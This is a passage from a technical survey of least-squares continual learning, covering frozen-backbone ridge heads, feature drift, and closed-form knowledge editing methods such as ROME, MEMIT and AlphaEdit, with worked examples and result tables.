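For any fixed features, there is an error that no linear head can avoid. Let X hold the features of all examples, including a column of ones if the head has a constant term. Every possible set of predictions XW is a weighted sum of the columns of X. The matrix

Π = X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ

projects the targets onto the space of all such sums, called the span of the features. This splits Y into a part ΠY inside the span and a part (I − Π)Y perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras's theorem,

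‖XW − Y‖² = ‖XW − ΠY‖² + ‖(I − Π)Y‖².

The head can reduce the first term to zero but cannot change the second. The lowest possible squared error is therefore ‖(I − Π)Y‖², and a ridge penalty can only increase it.

With one image each of P, Q and R, the targets for Q are (0, 1, 0). The best fit using a constant and x is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), with a squared error of ⅔. P and R each add ⅙, so the minimum total squared error for all three classes is 1. Adding x² as a feature reduces it to zero.

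If the data come in several tasks, their joint limit is the sum of the tasks' individual limits plus the error from task conflict. In this sense, conflict is also a shortage of features, so adding a feature that identifies the task can remove it.

Yao tested a case in which the missing feature was a product. Each image had three separate patches, each with one of two patterns, and the label depended on whether an odd or even number of patches had one particular pattern. This is a version of the exclusive-or problem, which no single linear layer can solve.

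| Backbone | Ridge head, backbone frozen | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 49.1% | 100% |
| ViT-Small (transformer) | 100% | 100% |

ResNet-18 averages its features over the image, so each feature is a sum of separate contributions from the patches. No weighted sum of these contributions equals the product of all three, and the ridge head did no better than guessing. The transformer's attention layers compare patches, and its frozen features already contained the information the head needed.

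The ResNet result applies to a head without a random expansion. The answer depends only on how many patches have each pattern. If the averaged features preserve these counts, a nonlinear expansion could in principle recover the answer without changing the backbone.

An expansion cannot restore information that the backbone has lost. When Yao added small random changes to the weights of every layer of DINOv2, a refitted ridge head reached 48.2% accuracy. Training small added weight matrices in several layers gave 70.3%, so repairing the backbone recovered 22 points that refitting the head could not.

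The formula applies only to the training examples. With 100,000 random features and fewer independent examples, as in LoRanPAC, Π becomes the identity matrix and the limit is zero whatever the labels are. Such a perfect fit is weak evidence of accuracy on new images. If the backbone gives two kinds of image the same features, every expansion and head will give them the same outputs.

### When the backbone changes

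Training the backbone further can add missing features, but it also changes the features of old inputs, so the stored sums go out of date. This feature drift can bring back forgetting even though every update of the head is still exact.

Tasks A and B from the earlier examples have inputs (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) and targets 1 and 0. The joint solution (1, −1) fits both. If further training rotates all features by 30°, the same head returns 0.37 for A and −0.71 for B. The head (1.37, −0.37) would fit both tasks after the rotation, so no information has been lost, but the sums computed before the rotation still give (1, −1).

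New data do not necessarily repair this. If A's example appears again with its rotated features and the learner adds it to the old sums, the solution becomes (1.14, −0.75), which returns 0.61 for A and −0.43 for B. The old and new versions of the features now act like conflicting tasks, although the tasks themselves do not conflict.

#### Attempted corrections

The simplest remedy is to adapt the backbone before collecting any sums. RanPAC does this when it trains additional weights on the first task and then freezes them. The sums never go out of date, but later tasks must use features adapted to the first.

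Other methods keep training the backbone and try to limit the forgetting this causes. McDonnell and colleagues describe SLCA, which trains the backbone at a lower learning rate than the head and then realigns the head using a stored covariance matrix for every class. With 768 features and 100 classes, these matrices take about 240 megabytes. Sezer describes ProNC, which adds penalties to the loss to hold the features of old classes steady. Both reduce drift or its effects, but neither guarantees that the features stay fixed, as a frozen backbone does.

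If the drift is linear, a learner can correct the sums exactly. Suppose that every old feature vector x has become xS for some known matrix S. The corrected sums are then

G → SᵀGS and M → SᵀM.

In the example, S is the 30° rotation, and these sums give the right head. A learner could estimate S by passing new images through both the old and the new backbone and fitting one set of features to the other. The estimate would be reliable only along directions that the new images cover, and a deep network's features generally do not change linearly. In the biography experiment, for instance, the hidden states of old facts shared one large shift, which this kind of correction could remove, but each state also changed in its own way.

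Simple corrections for changed features can fall well short. In one of Yao's tests, heavy frost in the images, rather than further training, changed DINOv2's features. Rescaling each feature to match its spread on clean images brought accuracy to only 45.1%, compared with more than 97% on the clean ones.

#### Out-of-date targets

M can also go out of date because of its targets. Sezer tested target vectors that should have changed whenever a class arrived. The backbone was frozen and G was correct, but accuracy on all classes seen so far fell from 94.8% after the first task to 1.0% after the last, which is chance level for 100 classes. The ordinary ridge head fell from 94.8% to 68.6%, so the growing number of classes explains about 26 points of the drop and the out-of-date targets explain the other 68. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy ended at 0.5%, also chance level.

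Out-of-date targets are easier to repair than out-of-date features. A learner that keeps M in its zero-and-one form can multiply it by the current target vectors at any time, because the changes to those vectors are known exactly. Correcting for feature drift would require knowing how the features have changed for images the learner no longer has.

### Measuring the head and the backbone separately

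In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of 5 to 15 text-classification tasks, such as recognizing the topic of a text or the intent behind a customer's question. To distinguish lost features from lost access to those features, they evaluated the same models in three ways: with the head trained alongside the backbone, with a new linear probe on the frozen features, and by measuring how well the features separate the classes without any trained head. For the last measure, they mainly clustered the features and compared the clusters with the true labels.

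The three measures gave very different results. Under plain sequential fine-tuning, the heads of the text-generating models lost an average of 86.7 points on earlier tasks. In the models that only classify text, a new probe lost almost no accuracy under most training methods. Class separation in the backbone declined, but much less than the head's accuracy.

#### Retaining and learning in the backbone

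Kim and colleagues then compared how much of a task's score survived later training with how much the score had risen when the model trained on that task. In the backbone, the correlation averaged −0.74 and was negative in all 150 combinations of model, clustering method and metric, so backbones that retained more of the old tasks tended to gain less from new ones. The correlation was weaker for the trained head, where it averaged −0.13, and the probe, where it averaged −0.19, and its sign varied in both.

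Part of this correlation arises because the score just after training on a task is added when calculating the gain and subtracted when calculating retention. If the scores before training, after training and at the end varied independently and by equal amounts, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of −0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and rely on the contrast with the head and probe, which use the same formulas. But if scores just after training vary less at the head than in the backbone, the overlap matters less there. The 150 combinations are also closely related, so they do more to show that the result does not depend on one choice of method than to provide independent evidence.

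Measures that do not use clustering also support the finding. When accuracy was based on class averages, the correlation was −0.87 across 27 further combinations of model, dataset and training method.

On Banking77, a set of questions to a bank, training only small additional matrices in Llama-3.2-1B lowered class separation by 1.91 points on old tasks and raised it by 2.70 on new ones. Full fine-tuning produced larger changes in both directions, with a loss of 3.71 points on old tasks and a gain of 6.06 on new ones. Measurements at the trained head obscured this difference in forgetting, because both methods lost more than 82 points there on old tasks.

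A completely frozen backbone is the extreme case, since its features neither lose nor gain anything. Kim and colleagues excluded two such methods from the correlation because both quantities are zero by construction. A ridge head on a frozen backbone can learn new classes, but only by combining existing features in new ways.

#### What refitting the head recovers

Kim and colleagues froze text-generating models after sequential training and retrained only the output layer to find out how much a better one could recover. Joint training of the whole model averaged 96.38% accuracy.

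| Sequential training method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with refitted head (%) | Share of gap to joint training recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.07 | 74.73 | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.72 | 95.56 | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.63 | 94.14 | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.63 | 94.51 | 96.6% |

The last three methods limit forgetting through replay or distillation, in which a model learns to match another model's outputs. Their backbones kept nearly all the information that the tasks required, and most of the loss occurred because the classifier could no longer use it. Plain fine-tuning also damaged the features themselves, to a degree that depended on the data. Refitting the classifier closed almost the whole gap on TACRED, a set of sentences labelled with the relation between two named things, but left a gap of about 44 points on FewRel, another set of this kind.

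These figures are upper estimates, because the experimenters refitted the head for each task before testing. In a more realistic version, they refitted it once after each stage of training, using about one stored example per class. This raised final accuracy by an average of 23.8 points across four combinations of dataset and method with Llama-3.2-1B.

Both versions use examples from the old tasks, which a least-squares memory does not keep.

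### Does a strong backbone need to change?

Defenders of frozen backbones reply that a strong pretrained network seldom needs to change. McDonnell and colleagues conclude that simple methods have not yet used the full potential of pretrained models, and Zhuang and colleagues argue that the benefits of freezing greatly outweigh the loss in accuracy. The DINOv2 test supports this view, since the error on 50 classes was already 3% to 4% and a better backbone could add little accuracy. RanPAC's results also support it, because its scores are close to those of joint training.

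But RanPAC came that close with a backbone already adapted to the first task. This adaptation slightly changes the backbone, and it works if later tasks need similar features. ACIL's designers acknowledge that its backbone, trained on half of the classes, was weaker for the other half. *GACL* names the need for a well-trained backbone as the method's major limitation.

Many of the favourable comparisons also can't show how much freezing the backbone reduces performance. In the *GACL* experiments, every method used the same frozen backbone, so the results rank the methods but don't test the effect of freezing. Testing that requires comparing a joint ridge head with a network whose layers were all trained on the same data. In Yao's patch test, the difference was 51 points for ResNet-18 and zero for ViT-Small. The difference therefore depends on whether the backbone already computes what the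 task needs, as well as on how strong the backbone is overall.

Kim and colleagues found that larger language models kept their features better under plain fine-tuning, while their ability to gain from new tasks improved less consistently with size. Large backbones may be good enough to freeze, but training them also does less harm. With replay or distillation, and a head refitted on old examples, trained backbones came within about 2 points of joint training.

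Freezing the backbone is a reasonable choice when new tasks resemble the pretraining data, or when the learner is not allowed to keep old examples. A user can check whether it suits a new task by comparing the ridge head's error on held-out examples with that of a fully trained network. If the gap is large, the user can unfreeze the backbone, but this makes the sums for all earlier tasks out of date.

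## Closed-form edits to the weights of language models

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a language model, such as who runs a company, without retraining it. It applies the least-squares update inside the network rather than at its head. Each edit is a task with one example, so a long series of edits tests whether closed-form updates avoid forgetting in a deep network.

### A layer as a store of facts

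Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The block multiplies the token's features by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov reported in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that blocks in the middle layers store facts, such as the city in which the Space Needle stands. Their editing method, ROME, treats W as an associative memory that maps a key k to a value v. The key is the input to W at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), and the value is W's output there.

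To change a fact, ROME first runs the model to obtain the key. It then uses gradient descent to search for a value that would make the model give the new answer. Finally, it changes W so that the key returns this value exactly, while the outputs for all other keys change as little as possible in total squared error:

W = W₀ + G₀⁻¹kᵀ(v − kW₀) / (kG₀⁻¹kᵀ).

W₀ is the original matrix, and G₀ is an estimate of G for the keys that the model already uses. A full delta step would move the weights along kᵀ, whereas ROME moves them along G₀⁻¹kᵀ, which favours directions that rarely appear in the old keys.

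Suppose that W₀ = (1, 0) correctly returns 1 for task A's key, (1, 0), and that G₀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0.01]] because nearly all old keys lie along A's. The new fact has task B's key, (0.707, 0.707), and the value 0. A delta step changes the weights to (0.5, −0.5), which halves the answer for A. ROME changes them to (0.99, −0.99), which returns 0.99 for A and 0 for B.

### Thousands of facts in one update

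Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to many facts at once with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT includes the new facts in the squared error along with the old ones. If the rows of K and V hold the new keys and values, the solution is

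W = W₀ + (G₀ + KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ(V − KW₀).

This is one step of recursive least squares, with G₀ in place of the old G + λI. The derivation assumes that pretraining left W₀ at the least-squares solution for the old facts. The formula doesn't depend on this assumption, because penalizing changes to the old outputs gives the same formula.

The parts of the formula come from three places:

- **Keys.** The editor runs the model on each subject after several random prefixes and averages the inputs to W at the subject's last token.
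- **Values.** Gradient descent finds a change δ in the hidden state that makes the model give the new answer. MEMIT spreads δ over several layers (3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J), starting with the lowest. It recomputes the keys after editing each layer.
- **G₀.** Nobody has the full set of keys from pretraining, so the editor averages kᵀk over a sample of ordinary text and multiplies the average by a constant, typically 15,000.

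The constant sets how strongly an edit preserves the old outputs. In Llama 3 8B, W has 14,336 inputs. For a key typical of the sample, kG₀⁻¹kᵀ is about 14,336/15,000, so a single edit closes only about half the gap between the old output and the target. This can be enough, because the new answer only has to become the most likely one.

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 false statements from their CounterFact dataset into GPT-J. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, for the original and for rephrased prompts. It also shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar, unedited subjects. The fluency score falls when the model's text is repetitive.

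| Method | New facts (%) | Rephrased (%) | Similar subjects (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| MEMIT, all at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| Fine-tuning, all at once | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| ROME, one at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |

With sequential ROME edits, the model's performance began to decline at 32 edits, and after 10,000 it chose between the two answers no better than chance. MEMIT avoided this collapse by solving for all the facts together. Its score on similar subjects still fell by about ten points, and none of that loss can come from the order of the edits.

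### Confining edits to unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues proposed a stricter way to protect old facts in *AlphaEdit* (2024). Their method computes a projection N onto the directions that old keys do not use, called the null space, and allows W to change only along those directions:

W_new = W + (N(G_edits + KᵀK) + μI)⁻¹NKᵀ(V − KW).

G_edits is the running sum of kᵀk over earlier edits, and μ is a small penalty. The old keys no longer appear in the sum because N is supposed to protect them completely.

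In the example, if every old key lies exactly along (1, 0), only the second weight can change. With negligible μ, the edit gives (1, −1), which fits both A and B. But if the new fact has the key (1, 0), then NKᵀ is zero and the edit does nothing. MEMIT could still make this edit by allowing some error in the old output.

According to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), the original experiments showed better results than MEMIT on three models, including after several thousand sequential edits.

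### From gradual decline to collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli described the typical course of sequential editing in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). As edits accumulated, models slowly forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, then collapsed. Researchers responded by including earlier edits in the update, as AlphaEdit does, or by trimming each change to the weights.

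*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested these remedies with 10,000 edits applied one at a time. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed by about 2,000 edits. The models lost the new facts and could no longer classify the sentiment of film reviews. MEMIT still worked when it made all 10,000 edits at once, so the failure was order loss.

They then derived a sequential version that matches the batch solution after every edit. It uses the original model to compute each fact's key k and value v, and edits each layer independently. Their paper compares three update rules, each of which adds a multiple of the correction to W. The last column applies them to a one-weight example in which the old text contributes 1 to G, every key is 1, and the target output for each of 10,000 edits is 1 higher than the original output.

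| Rule | Keys counted in G | Correction | Upper bound on weight growth after t edits | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | old text, newest edit | v − kW₀ | proportional to t | 5,000 |
| History-regularized | old text, all edits | v − kW₀ | proportional to log t | 8.8 |
| Exact | old text, all edits | v − kW | constant | 0.9999 |

The first two rules repeat a correction that earlier edits have already made. If they computed the correction from the current weights, the change would approach 1 under both, and the history-regularized rule would equal the exact one. Real editors usually compute keys and targets on the edited model, so this example does not fully explain why they collapse. Liu and colleagues note that keys and corrections can grow as the weights grow, which would produce a runaway feedback loop near collapse.

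The exact version of MEMIT degraded far less. The next table shows its results for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact. A new fact counts as learned only if it is the model's top answer, and an unrelated fact counts as preserved only if the top answer is still the original one. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Edits | New facts (%) | Rephrased (%) | Unrelated facts (%) | MMLU (%) | Sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
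| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 81.5 |

General ability hardly changed. The scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests tests of about 200 questions, so a drop of two points may be chance. But success on new facts fell by 7.5 points, and the score on unrelated facts fell by about a fifth. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, success fell from 94.8% to 90.9% over the same range.

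#### Rounding errors as order loss

The batch editor also scored 91.3% after 10,000 edits, so the order of the edits does not explain the decline on CounterFact. Order did matter when rounding errors accumulated. Liu and colleagues did the same calculation in three ways at 32-bit precision and measured success on new facts.

| Computation | CounterFact, 2,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
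|---|---|---|---|
| Batch editing | 97.6% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Recursive update of inverse and weights | 95.3% | 81.2% | 83.9% |
| New inverse each time, recursive weights | 96.9% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| Solution from running sums | 97.6% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

Recursive least squares lost 10 points to rounding on CounterFact, while solving again from the sums lost nothing. But the paper's speed advantage comes from the recursive version, which took 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, compared with 15 to 28 hours for other editors. Solving from the sums after every edit would probably take about as long as the slower methods, since inverting a matrix for each of five layers takes about three seconds per edit. An editor could save time by adding each fact to the sums immediately and solving only occasionally.

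#### Other methods for long sequences

Other recent methods also keep working after thousands of edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20,000 edits with a method that protects the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) edited sparse sets of components and reports that models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics after 3,000 edits.

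*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies two editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, that normalize their inputs using statistics from all edits so far. Both handled 20,000 edits, but performance collapsed immediately without the normalization. In Liu and colleagues' tests, RLEdit scored zero after 6,000 edits. Those tests applied edits one at a time, while *More Edits, More Stable* applied them in 200 batches of 100. Results for "sequential editing" are therefore hard to compare unless the batch size is the same.

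### Where the guarantee breaks down

The least-squares guarantee requires a correct G, fixed keys and an output that is linear in the trained weights. None of these conditions fully holds in a language model, and experiments have isolated only some of the effects of violating them.

#### G comes from a sample

AlphaEdit would leave the outputs for old keys unchanged if N removed every old key completely. Liu, Liu and Li tested this in *BetaEdit* (2026) by applying 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The outputs drifted further as edits accumulated, often further than under MEMIT, which doesn't guarantee that they stay unchanged.

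*BetaEdit* attributes the drift to a null space that is only approximate. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), it is approximate because editors estimate it from a finite sample of keys. The eigenvalue threshold is another possible source of error. *FisherEdit* (2026) explains that AlphaEdit treats a direction as occupied only if its eigenvalue in the sample exceeds this threshold. Old keys may still have small components in the remaining directions, and an edit there changes their outputs. The measurement shows that old outputs are not fully protected, but it does not separate the effect of the sample from that of the threshold.

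#### Edits change the keys of later layers

Editing one layer causes feature drift in later layers, so the sums stored for those layers go out of date. Liu and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing their independent layers with MEMIT's original procedure, which spreads each change over several layers. They compared batch editing with two sequential versions that solve from running sums. The table shows success on new facts for Qwen3-8B after 10,000 edits.

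| Version | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| Sequential, targets from the original model | 89.7% | 88.8% |
| Sequential, targets from the edited model | 93.8% | 98.3% |

With the same kind of targets as in batch editing, out-of-date sums lowered the score by about 2.5 points. Computing each target on the edited model more than made up for this loss. The new targets define a different least-squares problem, so the batch solution's score is not an upper limit. The result also shows that computing targets on an edited model does not by itself cause collapse.

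#### Unused directions run out

A matrix with 14,336 inputs can store at most that many independent keys exactly, and far fewer if edits must also avoid every direction that old keys use. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits keeps growing and increasingly constrains new ones. EvoEdit's method updates the projection after each edit so that later edits also avoid the new keys. This protects earlier edits but leaves fewer directions available for later ones.

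The 7.5-point decline under exact editing is consistent with a memory that is filling up, but overlapping keys could also cause it. None of these experiments tested which explanation is right by varying the width of the matrix.

#### The weights grow

The weight norm, which measures the overall size of a matrix's entries, tends to rise before a model fails. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs with history-regularized MEMIT, it rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as sentiment accuracy and recall of the new facts fell. Under exact editing of Qwen3-8B, the norm of the first edited layer rose only from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, and its growth slowed towards the end.

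Liu and colleagues tested four methods that limit growth by trimming each update. These kept the history-agnostic version of AlphaEdit working for only a few hundred more edits, which suggests that growth is not the main cause of collapse. Stronger trimming also made the edits less successful. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss of general ability closely tracked damage to the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices, so the direction of the changes seems to matter as well as their size.

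#### Related facts share keys

A transformer processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of a subject cannot depend on the words that follow. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan was born in" therefore have the same key but need different values, and MEMIT's formula can only produce a compromise between the two values. Meng and colleagues excluded contradictory answers to the same question, but edits for different facts about one subject can still conflict.

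*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests sequences of edits to related facts about the same subject. The overall score of its own method, RoSE, on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. The decline came far earlier than on CounterFact, but the tests and scores also differ. Isolating the effect of shared keys would require the same number of edits to the same kinds of facts, spread over different subjects.

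#### The answer is not linear in the edited matrix

The output of W is linear in its weights, but the model's answer also depends on all the later layers, so a small error in W's output may or may not change the answer. The target value comes from a gradient search on a few prompts, so even a perfect fit does not guarantee the right answer to a different question. Meng and colleagues point out that "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require separate edits.

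No experiment here tests this condition on its own. The closest test is recomputing targets on the edited model, which improved results, but the new targets may also have corrected damage from earlier edits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many edits are superficial and do not let the model reason from the new fact.

### Fine-tuning and external stores

Gradient fine-tuning can insert facts reliably but tends to damage more of the model. Yao compared three methods on Qwen3-8B with 32 CounterFact edits, each about a different subject. The closed-form edit changed the output layer, the ROME-style edit changed an inner layer, and the gradient method trained small added matrices (LoRA).

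| Method | New facts (%) | Other facts preserved (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form ridge edit | 87.5 | 90.6 | 5.04 |
| ROME-style edit | 96.9 | 65.6 | 5.53 |
| LoRA | 100 | 53.1 | 58.8 |

Each fact is worth about three points, so the first two methods differ by only three new facts. They differ much more clearly in preservation and perplexity. LoRA did better on 16 invented entities that the model had never encountered. It answered 7 of 16 questions that used a different sentence structure, while the closed-form edit, which can use only the frozen layers' existing features, answered none.

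Fine-tuning on one fact at a time did far worse. Liu and colleagues trained and merged a new LoRA module for every edit, and the success rate was zero after 300 edits on all three models they tested. In the 2022 experiment, fine-tuning GPT-J on 10,000 facts at once inserted 99.4% of them but ruined the model's fluency. Joshi and colleagues found that much of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning comes from poorly chosen settings, so neither result shows the best that fine-tuning can do.

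Methods that keep new facts in an external store avoid interference by leaving the original weights unchanged and looking up a fact when a question requires it. Liu and colleagues compared several such methods with the exact version of AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Where the new facts are | New facts (%) | Rephrased (%) | Unrelated facts (%) | Seconds per query |
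|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact AlphaEdit | edited weights | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 0.32 |
| IKE | examples in the prompt | 100 | 51.2 | 21.1 | 1.28 |
| GRACE | stored keys and values | 100 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 0.55 |
| MEMOIR | separate sparse memory | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 0.47 |
| WISE | added adapter | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 0.38 |
| SERAC | external memory with a classifier | 0 | 0 | 21.6 | 0.62 |

GRACE and SERAC leave the original weights unchanged and score only 21.6% on unrelated facts, so the unedited model probably scores about the same. Against that baseline, 10,000 exact edits lower the score by less than one percentage point.

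The stores fail mainly at matching a question to the right entry. GRACE answers every original prompt correctly but matches few rephrasings, while an edited matrix responds to any key close enough to the stored one. IKE depends on how well the model uses examples in its prompt. Its success fell to 75.3% on GPT-J and 61.0% on the smaller GPT-2 XL, so stronger models may benefit more. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) extends this approach with a selector that retrieves only the edits relevant to a question.
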